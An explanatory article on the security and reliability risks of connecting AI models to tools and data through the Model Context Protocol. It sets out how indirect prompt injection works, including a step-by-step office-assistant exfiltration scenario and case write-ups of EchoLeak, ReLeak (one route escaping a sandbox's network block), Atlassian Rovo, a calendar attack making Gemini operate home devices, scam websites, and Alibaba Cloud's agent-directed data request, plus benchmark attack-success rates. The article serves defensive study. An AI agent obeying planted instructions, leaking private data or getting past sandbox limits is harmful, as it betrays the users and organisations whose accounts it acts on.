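# Security and reliability risks of connecting AI models to external tools and data

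## How an AI model is connected to tools and data

A language model, the kind of AI system behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, takes in text and produces text. On its own, it can draft an email but cannot send it or read anyone's calendar. Companies therefore connect their models to outside systems, such as calendars, email, files and databases. A connection is any link that lets a model read from or act on such a system. Many connections now follow a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published in November 2024.

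Connecting a model to tools and data makes it far more useful, but also exposes the people who rely on it to risk. Text written by strangers can reach the model, and the model's output can change records or send messages in somebody's name. Attackers can exploit this, but harm can also happen by accident, when the model misreads a request or software fails halfway through a job.

### Context, tool calls and agents

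The context is all the text a model receives as input when it produces its next output. In an office chat product, it contains the application's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user attached, joined into one sequence. The model can draw only on the context and what it learned during training.

A tool call is model output in an agreed format that names a function and supplies values for it, such as a calendar search with a date range. The model only produces the call. The surrounding application recognises it, runs the function or passes the call to a program that can, and adds the result to the context. The model then uses that result to produce its next output. An agent is a model run in a loop of this kind, in which it chooses actions and uses their results to continue towards a goal.

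The application receives the model's output before executing it, so a developer can add checks at that point that do not depend on the model behaving well. Tool results are harder to check because they enter the same sequence of text as the user's instructions.

### From separate connectors to a shared standard

A connector is software that links an AI application to an outside service. Before MCP, developers often had to write a new connector for every pairing of application and service, so five applications and twenty services could require a hundred connectors. With a common standard, each application and each service implements the standard once, for a total of twenty-five implementations.

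In 2023, OpenAI introduced function calling, which let a developer describe functions to a model and get structured calls back, and the ChatGPT plug-in framework, which let other companies offer services inside ChatGPT. Both tied the connector to one vendor. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, engineers at Anthropic, designed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to work across vendors. They drew on the Language Server Protocol, a standard for adding support for programming languages to development tools, and the MCP specification cites it as an influence.

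Rival companies adopted the standard quickly. OpenAI did so in March 2025, and Google announced support the following month. In December 2025, Anthropic transferred the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block inside the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, the purpose was vendor-neutral governance.

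The latest usage figures date from 28 July 2026, when the maintainers released a major revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of the software development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build MCP software, at more than 400 million a month, four times the level at the start of the year. Anthropic also counted over 950 servers in Claude's directory of connectors and said that millions of people used them every day. The Model Context Protocol's release post (2026) put downloads at close to half a billion a month. Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users, since automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly. More informatively, Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, reported in the release post that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries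 on its service each month.

### Hosts, clients and servers

MCP divides the work among three kinds of program: hosts, servers and clients. The host is the AI application that a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server is a program that offers tools or data to the host, and in MCP it is usually the connector. Inside the host, a separate client handles the connection to each server. In an example from the architecture guide of the Model Context Protocol (2026), Visual Studio Code creates one client when it connects to Sentry, a service that tracks software errors, and another when it connects to a server for the user's files.

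A "server" in this sense can be local or remote. The file server in the example is local, meaning the host launches it on the user's own computer and exchanges messages with it directly. Sentry's remote server runs on Sentry's infrastructure, handles many customers at once, and communicates over HTTP, the protocol of the web.

Servers can offer tools, which are functions the model may call; resources, such as the contents of a file; and prompts, which are reusable templates for working with a model. The Model Context Protocol's design documents set the principle that a server should see neither the whole conversation nor the workings of other servers. *MCP Architecture*, from the unofficial guide modelcontextprotocol.info, illustrates this with an editor connected to a calculator server and a document search server. When the user wants a sum, the editor sends the numbers to the calculator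 server and gets the answer back, and the document server receives neither.

This isolation limits only what servers can read. The host merges the tools of all its servers into one list and returns all their results to one conversation, so text from one server can affect what the model sends to another, even though the servers never exchange messages directly.

Most useful servers also need permission to access an account. An access token is a credential that lets software act on an account, and its scope is what the credential permits. Someone connecting a mailbox signs in with the mail provider and approves a scope, such as "read mail" or "read and send mail". The provider then issues a token, which the software sends with each request. A valid token with the second scope shows that the software may send mail, but does not record why it is sending a particular message or whose idea it was.

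The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) tightened its authorization rules, which apply to connections over HTTP. The protocol's *Overview* (2026) specifies that local servers instead take their credentials from settings on the user's machine. Many early local servers had no authorization at all, Jaiswal (2026) writes in *MCP 2026-07-28*, a migration guide for the Agentic AI Foundation.

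### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical small wholesale company, the office assistant is an AI agent connected to a calendar, a mailbox and a customer database. The company's email provider runs the calendar and mailbox servers remotely. The database server is a local program that an employee downloaded and installed. The assistant has one token to read and change calendar events, another to read and send mail, and a database login that can read and change customer records.

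Suppose an employee types, "Move my meeting with the supplier and tell them." The table shows how the request moves through the system. It marks where text from outside the conversation enters the context, and where the assistant uses authority that the employee or the company has delegated to it.

| Step | What happens | Outside text entering the context | Authority used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each client fetches its server's list of tools, and the host places the list in the context | Tool descriptions, by the developers of the three servers | At most, permission to see the list |
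| 2 | The employee's request joins the context | None | None |
| 3 | The model outputs a calendar search; the calendar server runs it and returns the meeting | The meeting's title and notes, which the supplier wrote in the invitation | Reading the calendar |
| 4 | The model outputs a mailbox search for a new time; the mail server returns the supplier's last message | The body of the supplier's email, which proposes Thursday at ten | Reading the mailbox |
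| 5 | The model outputs a call to move the meeting; the calendar server changes the entry | The calendar server's confirmation | Changing the calendar |
| 6 | The model outputs a call to send an email; the mail server sends it | The mail server's confirmation | Writing to an outsider in the employee's name |
| 7 | The model tells the employee what it did | None | None |

The tool list in step 1 consists largely of prose. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool. Its entry contains a name, the sentence "Get current weather information for a location" and a schema that formally specifies the values the tool accepts, in this case a city name or zip code. The calendar's entry for moving a meeting would look much the same. The model usually has no other information about the tool, so it relies on the description to judge when to call it and what to send.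 The list can also change during a conversation. A server may notify the client that its tools have changed, and the host then fetches the new list and updates what the model can use.

From step 3 onwards, the Model Context Protocol rules treat tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can pick and call them without the user naming any. The host intercepts each call, routes it to the right client and adds the server's reply to the conversation. Failed calls also add text. If the model had tried to move the meeting to a date in the past, the calendar server could have returned an explanation. Clients should pass such explanations to the model so that it can correct the values and try again. This is useful, but it also gives whoever controls the server another way to add text to the context.

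Step 4 was needed because the employee never gave a new time. The assistant could have asked the employee for one, but it looked in the mailbox instead, as a human assistant might, so the supplier's email determined how the calendar changed. The employee wanted the assistant to act on the supplier's message, and an assistant that ignored everything outsiders wrote could not have finished the job. But a hostile instruction would arrive by the same route and in the same form as the supplier's proposal.

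The request did not involve the customer database, but the database's tool descriptions stayed in the context throughout and its login remained open. If something in the invitation or the email had led the model to output a database query, the query would have run unless the host or the database server had a check to stop it. By step 6, the assistant could also have emailed the answer to someone outside the company.

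### The stateless revision of July 2026

The trace follows the version of MCP that took effect on 28 July 2026. Until then the protocol was stateful, meaning that client and server each remembered earlier exchanges. A client opened the connection with a handshake, and a remote server could answer with a session identifier that the client had to include in every later request. According to Jaiswal, this suited the original setting, in which one desktop application exchanged messages with one process on the same computer. It worked poorly for large services, because a company that spread its traffic over many machines had to keep sending each client back to the machine that held its session or give all the machines a shared store of sessions.

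The revision removed the handshake and the session. Every request now carries the protocol version and a list of the features the client supports, so any copy of a server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The host still keeps the whole conversation, and the model's context works as before.

In the new version of the Model Context Protocol, a server keeps track of unfinished work by returning an identifier, such as the number of a shopping basket, which the model copies into its next call. The maintainers argue in the release candidate announcement that this often works better than a hidden session, since the model can see the identifier and pass it between tools. They also advise servers to check on every call that the caller has a right to the basket. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the overhaul as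 moving critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators. Some old and new versions cannot work together.

### What MCP cannot enforce, and what it did not create

The November 2025 specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets out principles for safe use, including that users must consent to every data access and operation and that hosts must obtain consent before they invoke any tool. The maintainers concede that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and they call on developers to build consent and access controls into their own applications. The draft of the 2026 revision contains the same sentence about enforcement.

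MCP can't enforce user consent because it fixes the form of the messages between client and server, while consent happens in the application's interface. The architecture guide leaves each application to decide how to use its model and manage the context. At step 6, one host might show the employee the email before sending it and another might send it at once, and both could still exchange valid MCP messages.

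The wording of the principles is also weaker than it first appears. The specification gives words such as "must" and "should" formal force only when they are in capitals, and the consent principles use a lower-case "must". The advice to developers does use capitals, but the word is "SHOULD". Under the Model Context Protocol rules for tools, there likewise SHOULD always be a human able to deny a call. Servers do have some formal duties, including validating inputs and implementing proper access controls, but a client cannot tell from a well-formed reply whether the server did either.

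Most of the risks in the office example come with any model that reads outside text and acts on outside systems, whether or not it uses MCP. If the company's programmer had written all three connectors by hand, using the function calling of 2023, the supplier's email would still enter the context, the assistant would still hold a token for sending mail, and the model could still pick the wrong meeting.

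Some risks grow because of how MCP works. With plain function calling, the application's own developer usually writes the tool descriptions. Under MCP, another party usually writes them, the host fetches them while it is running, and they can change after the user has approved the connection. Tool names need only be unique within one server, so two servers may each offer a tool named "search". Servers also report their own names, which are not verified, and the maintainers warn developers against relying on those names for security decisions. Hand-written connectors also have bugs, but a bug in a popular shared library affects everyone who built on it. The designers wanted servers to be "extremely easy to build" and easy to combine, and companies will probably add more connections if adding them takes little work.

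### Deliberate and accidental failures

A security failure is one that somebody causes on purpose, while a reliability failure is unintended, but both can do the same damage. Suppose the assistant sends the meeting details and a private note about prices to the wrong company. This is a security failure if an outsider planted text in an invitation to make it happen, and a reliability failure if the model confused two suppliers with similar names in the address book.

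The distinction between accidental errors and attacks matters most when estimating how often things will go wrong. A company can measure the rate of accidental errors by running the assistant on ordinary work, and that rate should hold as long as the work and the software stay much the same. Attackers look for unusual cases that ordinary work never turns up, and they can change their approach after a failed attempt. A thousand clean runs on normal requests are therefore good evidence about accidents but poor evidence about attacks. The same remedy can still work against both. For example, a rule that the assistant may write only to people already invited to the meeting would have blocked the misdirected email whether an accident or an attack caused it.

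Two rules of probability help with both kinds of failure. Suppose that each of *n* independent events has probability *p*. Each one fails to happen with probability 1 − *p*, so none of them happens with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one happens is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If an assistant handles 100 messages and each has a 1% chance of causing a harmful action, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

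The other rule concerns tasks in which everything has to go right. If a task has *n* independent steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, all of them succeed with probability

*p*^*n*.

The supplier request took four tool calls. If each call succeeds 98% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 92% of the time. A task with twenty such calls succeeds about 67% of the time.

Both rules assume independence, which real systems often lack. If a single software bug determines whether all 100 messages cause harm or none does, the chance of any harm stays at 1%, far below 63%. The formulas overestimate the risk when errors share a cause in this way. If an attacker learns from each failed attempt, *p* rises from one attempt to the next, and a calculation based on the first attempt underestimates the risk.

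## Prompt injection through retrieved content

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as an instruction. Researchers call it indirect when the model retrieves the text, for example in an email, a web page or a file. The attacker then needs no access to the AI application. In the office example, an outsider would only have to write to the company and wait for the assistant to read the message. The injection fails if the model ignores the planted text.

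*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had mostly studied users who typed manipulative prompts into a chatbot themselves. The paper showed that a third party could manipulate a model remotely by placing text where the model was likely to retrieve it. Greshake and colleagues tested the attack on Bing's chat assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, on code-completion tools, and on applications they built for the purpose. Bing's assistant could read the web page a user had open, and instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

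Greshake and colleagues also described attacks that office assistants have since made practical. An assistant that can read email, access personal data and send email could receive an attacker's instruction in a message, then use the data and its ability to send email to carry it out. It could also forward the instruction to other people's assistants, spreading it like a computer worm. The attacker would need little technical skill and might only have to state a goal, since a capable model can work out the steps itself.

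### Jailbreaking and misinformation

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its developer's rules, for instance by asking it to play a character who has no restrictions. In indirect prompt injection, the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker, and may have asked only for a summary of the day's mail.

The two attacks also differ in what the attacker wants from the model. A jailbreaker typically wants output that the model should refuse to give anyone. An attacker who injects instructions may want an ordinary action, such as looking up a customer record or sending an email, that is wrong only because of who requested it. Training the assistant to refuse harmful requests gives limited protection because it routinely performs such actions for its users.

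Prompt injection differs from misinformation in a source because it changes the assistant's task. Suppose the supplier's email proposes Thursday at ten, but the supplier will be away that day. If the assistant moves the meeting to that time, it has still done what the employee wanted, and a human assistant would have made the same mistake. But if the email leads the assistant to send out the customer list, the assistant is doing a job the employee never gave it.

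### Why SQL injection has a cure and prompt injection does not

The term "prompt injection", which dates from 2022, suggests a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. If a web form asks for a surname and the program pastes whatever the visitor types into an SQL command, a visitor can alter the command by typing a fragment of SQL. The visitor may then be able to read or change the whole database.

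Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the surname separately. The database engine treats the surname only as a value to store or look up, so nothing a visitor types there can become a command.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned security professionals in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* not to expect a similar remedy for AI models. The warning is based on how a language model processes text. The model receives its whole context, including the supplier's email, as one sequence of tokens, or small pieces of text, and predicts the next token from everything that came before. Nothing in this procedure separates commands from data.

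Developers try to add the distinction between instructions and data afterwards, by putting tags around retrieved content or training the model to prioritise the user's words over apparent instructions in a document. This can make the model less likely to follow instructions in an email, but it still processes the tags and the email through the same prediction. By contrast, a database engine running a parameterised query cannot execute a surname as a command. David C therefore thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises companies to plan for the remaining risk. A system that cannot tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model.

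Office assistants face a further difficulty that better labelling would not remove, because they may have to act on what outside text says. A surname never needs to affect which operation a database performs, but the assistant had to use the supplier's email to set the new meeting time. Even a model that perfectly recognised the email as outside text would have to judge which of the email's requests were covered by what the employee had asked for.

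Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. The attacks became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better tools and defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build AI models into most of their applications.

### From an email to stolen data

Suppose an outsider wants the wholesale company's customer records. The outsider sends an email about a delivery meeting and includes instructions for any AI assistant to look up the records and send them to an address the outsider controls. The next day, an employee asks the assistant when the supplier can meet. Five steps must then succeed for the theft to work.

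| Step | What the attacker needs | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives in the mailbox | The company's email address | Blocking unknown senders, which would also block new customers |
| The assistant retrieves the email | An employee's request that leads to a matching search | Searching only messages from the supplier's known address |
| The model follows the planted passage | A model that departs from the employee's request | Training and filters, which make this less likely |
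| The assistant reads the customer database | An open connection and a login that permits the query | Withholding the database from scheduling tasks |
| The assistant sends the records out | Some route by which data can reach an outsider | A fixed list of recipients, or an employee's approval of each message |

Exfiltration means moving private data to a place an outsider can read. This attack exfiltrates data only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. If the assistant retrieves the email half the time, the model then follows the passage 2% of the time, and the last two steps always succeed, the attack works 1% of the time. Better training might cut the 2% to 0.2%, which would reduce the attack's success rate to 0.1%. If the assistant has no access to the database, this attack can't expose the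 records, however the model behaves.

A company can't rely on blocking the last step, sending data out, until it has found every route the data could take. Email is an obvious route, but the assistant may also be able to open web addresses or save files that other software processes later. Some attacks don't require access to the database or a way to send anything out. For example, an outsider who only wants to disrupt the company could have the assistant delete a week's meetings.

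David C recommends judging the possible damage by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. Protection should consist mainly of fixed limits on what the system can do, since attempts to keep hostile text away from the model will sometimes fail. David C also suggests logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, and the failed ones may reveal it.

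### EchoLeak and ReLeak

The best-known demonstrations target Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. In June 2025 Aim Labs, a research team at the security company Aim Security, published an attack called EchoLeak that started with a single email to an employee. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, because Copilot processed it automatically. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack.

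EchoLeak could expose anything in Copilot's context, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. That could include internal memos and strategy documents, and neither the employee nor the company's administrators would notice the theft. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called it an extended version of an attack that researchers had already found in a dozen products. In the usual version, planted instructions lead the assistant to put private data inside a web link, and the data reaches the attacker's server when the user clicks the link, but EchoLeak required no click. Aim Labs had reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by the time of publication. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

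On 3 December 2026, the same team, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). Each began with an email containing hidden instructions. The employee did not have to open it but did have to use Copilot. When the employee asked an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material and followed the instructions. It could then collect any confidential information the employee had permission to see (Antipov, 2026, *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*).

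The attacks differed in how they extracted information. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which Copilot placed confidential text inside the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically loaded the image through Bing, Microsoft's search service, and Bing's servers passed the text to the attacker.

In another attack, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in it, and Microsoft's background software later followed the link. Antipov reported that in the researchers' tests, the data left even if nobody opened the file. It left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, so an employee watching the conversation would not have seen it happen.

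The remaining attack used Copilot's ability to write and run small programs. Copilot runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that the sandbox has no network connection, but the researchers got around this restriction and sent data straight to an outside server. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the sandbox on 17 September, the document route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. The fixes are on Microsoft's servers, so customers have nothing to install, and Cato knows of no customer whose data was stolen. Faisal quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in a pessimistic view, but the flaws support that view.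 Microsoft's defences against injected instructions blocked none of the three attacks. A year and a half after EchoLeak, attackers could still get hostile instructions into the model by email, and Copilot's newer abilities had given them more ways to extract data.

According to Antipov, the researchers found the flaws by directing AI agents to generate test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. An attacker could automate the search in the same way.

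In June 2026 Varonis Threat Labs disclosed SearchLeak, an attack on Copilot that could extract material from a victim's mailbox, calendar and stored files. It required the victim to click a link, as the Cloud Security Alliance noted. The link contained the instructions, so SearchLeak used no retrieved email. Training staff to be careful with links could reduce the risk from such an attack, but would have done nothing against ReLeak.

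### Files and calendar invitations

Malicious instructions can arrive in uploaded files as well as in email. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a demonstration attack on Rovo, an AI agent from Atlassian, whose products include Jira, for tracking tasks, and Confluence, for shared documents. A user found a guide to organising tasks, uploaded it to Rovo and asked for help with some Jira tickets. Following instructions hidden in the guide, Rovo added the contents of tickets and documents to the end of a web address and opened the address with its tool for retrieving web pages. The attacker could then read the data in the website's logs.

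Rovo did not ask for approval before it opened the address. PromptArmor found that the attack still worked when web search was switched off for the whole organisation, because the setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but left it with the tool for opening pages. If the user came back to the chat later, it showed the suggested ticket changes and no trace of the theft.

PromptArmor, a company that assesses the security of AI products, calls this a zero-click attack, although the user uploaded the file. Other sources, including support tickets written by customers, could carry the same instructions without an upload. PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaw on 23 May 2026. Atlassian acknowledged the report but did not respond to later messages, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings more than two months later.

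Outsiders can also inject instructions through calendar invitations, because people commonly accept them from other organisations and an assistant reads their titles and notes. Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair demonstrated this against Google's Gemini assistant in *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025). They sent a user an invitation containing instructions, which entered Gemini's context when the user later asked about upcoming events. In some of the demonstrations, Gemini then operated devices in the user's home, opening shutters and switching on a boiler. Blocking data exfiltration would not have prevented this, because the attack on the devices did not depend on getting any data out. Google added defences after the researchers reported the problem.

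### Evidence of use by criminals

Researchers carried out all these attacks on office assistants as demonstrations, and nobody has publicly identified a victim. The lack of known victims is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it would be if victims could easily notice the attacks. EchoLeak gave users and administrators no visible warning, and Rovo's chat history looked normal afterwards.

Criminals have tried indirect prompt injection on the open web. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported two campaigns that hid instructions for AI agents in websites. Mascellino (2026) explained in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the attackers manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find the sites. They placed the instructions outside the visible part of the page or in page data meant for other software.

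One site posed as documentation for a Python library. It told agents working on a programming task that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, then led them through paying for the worthless key in cryptocurrency. The site also tried to cheat human programmers. Amit Banker of Zscaler suggested to SC Media that the low price may have been deliberate, since a few dollars would fall within the spending limits people typically give their agents.

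Zscaler then built an agent with access to the web and a means of payment, and ran it on the site in an isolated environment with 26 models. Four of them made the payment, including versions of Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. The trick could therefore work on an agent with the right tools, but it may not have earned the criminals anything. SC Media reported that the scammers' wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount that the site requested from agents.

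The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text instructed agents to treat the fake site as authoritative and rank it first. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the site as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. When Zscaler also supplied the real site, no model was fooled. This case is on the border between injection and misinformation. The hidden text was written as an instruction, but the models may have believed a false claim rather than followed an order, since accurate information was enough to correct them.

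Other security companies have reported criminal interest. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team Unit 42, describes web-based injections that the team observed in real use. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Together, these reports are good evidence that criminals are trying the technique, but the evidence that they have profited from it is much weaker. The known campaigns have targeted agents browsing the web, whereas the most damaging demonstrations involved company mailboxes and documents.

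### The Alibaba Cloud case

In the cases so far, criminals or people imitating them planted the text. An incident in December 2026 is harder to classify because the instructions came from a company whose service the user had chosen. A developer was using an AI agent with the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider of computing services. After about an hour of normal use, some requests began to fail. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the tool returned a long block of English text addressed to the agent instead of an ordinary error message.

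The text instructed the agent to send back the computer's login name, its public internet address and the location of the project's code. It also asked for the agent's task, operating instructions and list of tools. The cloud service needed none of this to handle the developer's requests. The developer supplied nothing, and there is no evidence that any other user's agent did.

On 2 December Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent such responses. It said they were a security measure triggered by an unusually high rate of requests, and that the details would have helped it distinguish abuse from normal use. It promised to stop using prompts as countermeasures. This explanation may be incomplete, because the developer found that a single request could produce the text if it carried the official tool's exact identifying string. However, the account may already have been flagged for the earlier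 heavy use. The Hacker News reports that one other forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

Whether this was an attempted prompt injection depends on what "untrusted" means. The developer trusted Alibaba Cloud to run programs and store data, and a check of the connection's security certificate indicated that the text came from the company. But trusting a company to provide a service does not give it authority over the user's agent. The definition works only if a source counts as untrusted whenever it lacks the authority to give the particular instruction, even if the user trusts it for other purposes. On that reading, the Alibaba Cloud text was an attempted injection, whatever the company's motive.

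Ordinary error messages can give instructions without being injections. When a calendar server replies that a meeting cannot start in the past and the agent should choose a later date, correcting the date helps complete the task the user set, so the user's request covers it. But a request to list a cloud account's databases does not cover handing over the agent's operating instructions, because doing so does not help produce the list.

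A provider may still have good reason to check who is using its service, and it can refuse access to anyone who declines. Alibaba Cloud could have returned a plain error asking the developer to verify the account, and the developer could then have decided whether to agree. Instead, the company addressed the demand to the agent, which could have handed over the information before its user saw the request.

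## How often prompt injection succeeds, and what training and filters achieve

Demonstrations such as EchoLeak prove that an attack can work, but not how often. To estimate the success rate, researchers run many attacks under set conditions and count how many succeed. These rates fell steeply for some leading models in 2026, but a published rate depends heavily on who is attacking, how many tries they get and what the assistant is doing.

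### Measuring resistance

Testers typically give the model an ordinary task, such as summarising the day's email, and plant an instruction with a different goal in one of the messages. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the planted goal. Testers also need to check whether the model completes the user's task, because an assistant that refuses to open any email would have an attack success rate of zero but couldn't summarise the messages.

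AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, set the pattern for later tests. It simulates an office workspace, a messaging service, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks and 629 test cases that each combine a user task with an attacker's goal. Code then checks the simulated accounts to see, for example, whether money has moved. AgentDojo measures how often the agent completes tasks when nobody attacks, how often it completes them under attack without doing anything the attacker wanted, and how often the attacker succeeds. In 2024, models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases, and a separate detector cut this to 8%.

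Many tests use a fixed list of attacks. These tests take few resources and treat every model alike, but a developer can train a model to resist familiar attacks and still leave it open to new ones. An adaptive attacker studies how the model or its defences respond and changes the next attempt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a July report on the model's abilities and safety, warns that fixed lists can give a false sense of security. It also reports that Claude models now score almost perfectly on most public tests, so those tests can't rank them.

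Anthropic replaced one such test with the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. The benchmark grew out of a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). Their paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes. For the benchmark, participants attacked leading models in 28 new scenarios, trying to make them leak private data, destroy files or spend money. The organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across models. Participants adapted their attacks as they wrote them, but the benchmark tests new models only with this fixed set.

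### Rates for Claude models

On this benchmark, a single attack on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Anthropic ran both models without extra safeguards.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against adaptive attackers. It used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, for coding and for computer use, in which the model operates a screen as a person would. For web browsing, it used attacks by professional testers. The table gives the results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

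| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Success per attempt, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In coding and computer use, the safeguards were probes that inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. For browsing, Anthropic used "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Without safeguards, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 was much higher, at about 7% per attempt in coding and computer use and 31.5% in browsing.

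The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is based on the zero in the last row. That result applies only with auto mode on, and 129 scenarios are too few to establish that the true rate is zero. If they were a random sample of the situations a browsing agent meets, attacks could succeed in up to 2.3% of those situations, with 95% confidence.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document. Among the models Anthropic listed for Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 5.5 was level with Claude Fable 5.1 in the group with the lowest attack success rates, according to *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開 GPT-6 Astra・Opus 5との性能比較、サイバー能力と安全対策を整理* (三村, 2026). Smaller models have improved too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec,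 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model released in October, largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers. It was weaker than Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mainly in computer use.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant than Opus 5, but Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that it became more vulnerable to instructions in text that users paste in themselves. This matters in an office, where an employee may well paste a supplier's email into the chat and ask for a reply. Earlier, Anthropic had also found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 before it added safeguards, which closed the gap in practice.

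### Figures that cannot be compared

The Opus 5 system card also reports results for other companies' models on Gray Swan's benchmark. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Attacks on two other versions of GPT-5.6 succeeded 30.4% and 43.9% of the time. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. That difference could only have helped the rivals, so it doesn't explain Claude's lead. However, Anthropic chose which results to publish, and the comparison covers neither GPT-6 Astra nor Gemini 4. Anthropic also warns against comparing Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with the others, because the competition's participants developed their attacks partly against that model.

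Results for one model in different settings are also hard to compare. In the coding test, Shade used what it had learned from training against earlier models, whereas in the computer-use test it trained directly on the test cases. The browsing test used human attackers and allowed ten attempts instead of 200. The higher rate for browsing in the table therefore doesn't show that browsing is riskier than coding.

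The setting can also change which model looks safest, so a company that wants an email assistant can't learn much from a coding score. Without safeguards, fewer than 0.5% of attempts succeeded against either Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Sonnet 5 in coding. In browsing, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5. VentureBeat reported a similar contrast for Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but failed to resist 17.8% of single attempts when it operated a screen.

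Comparing results over time is also risky because the tests change. The Decoder reported a 4.7% success rate for a single attack on Claude Opus 4.5 on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. Opus 5's 0.2% comes from different scenarios and attacks, so the two figures don't show a twentyfold improvement. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is better evidence of progress because Anthropic gave both models the same tests.

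### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each prompt injection attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred.

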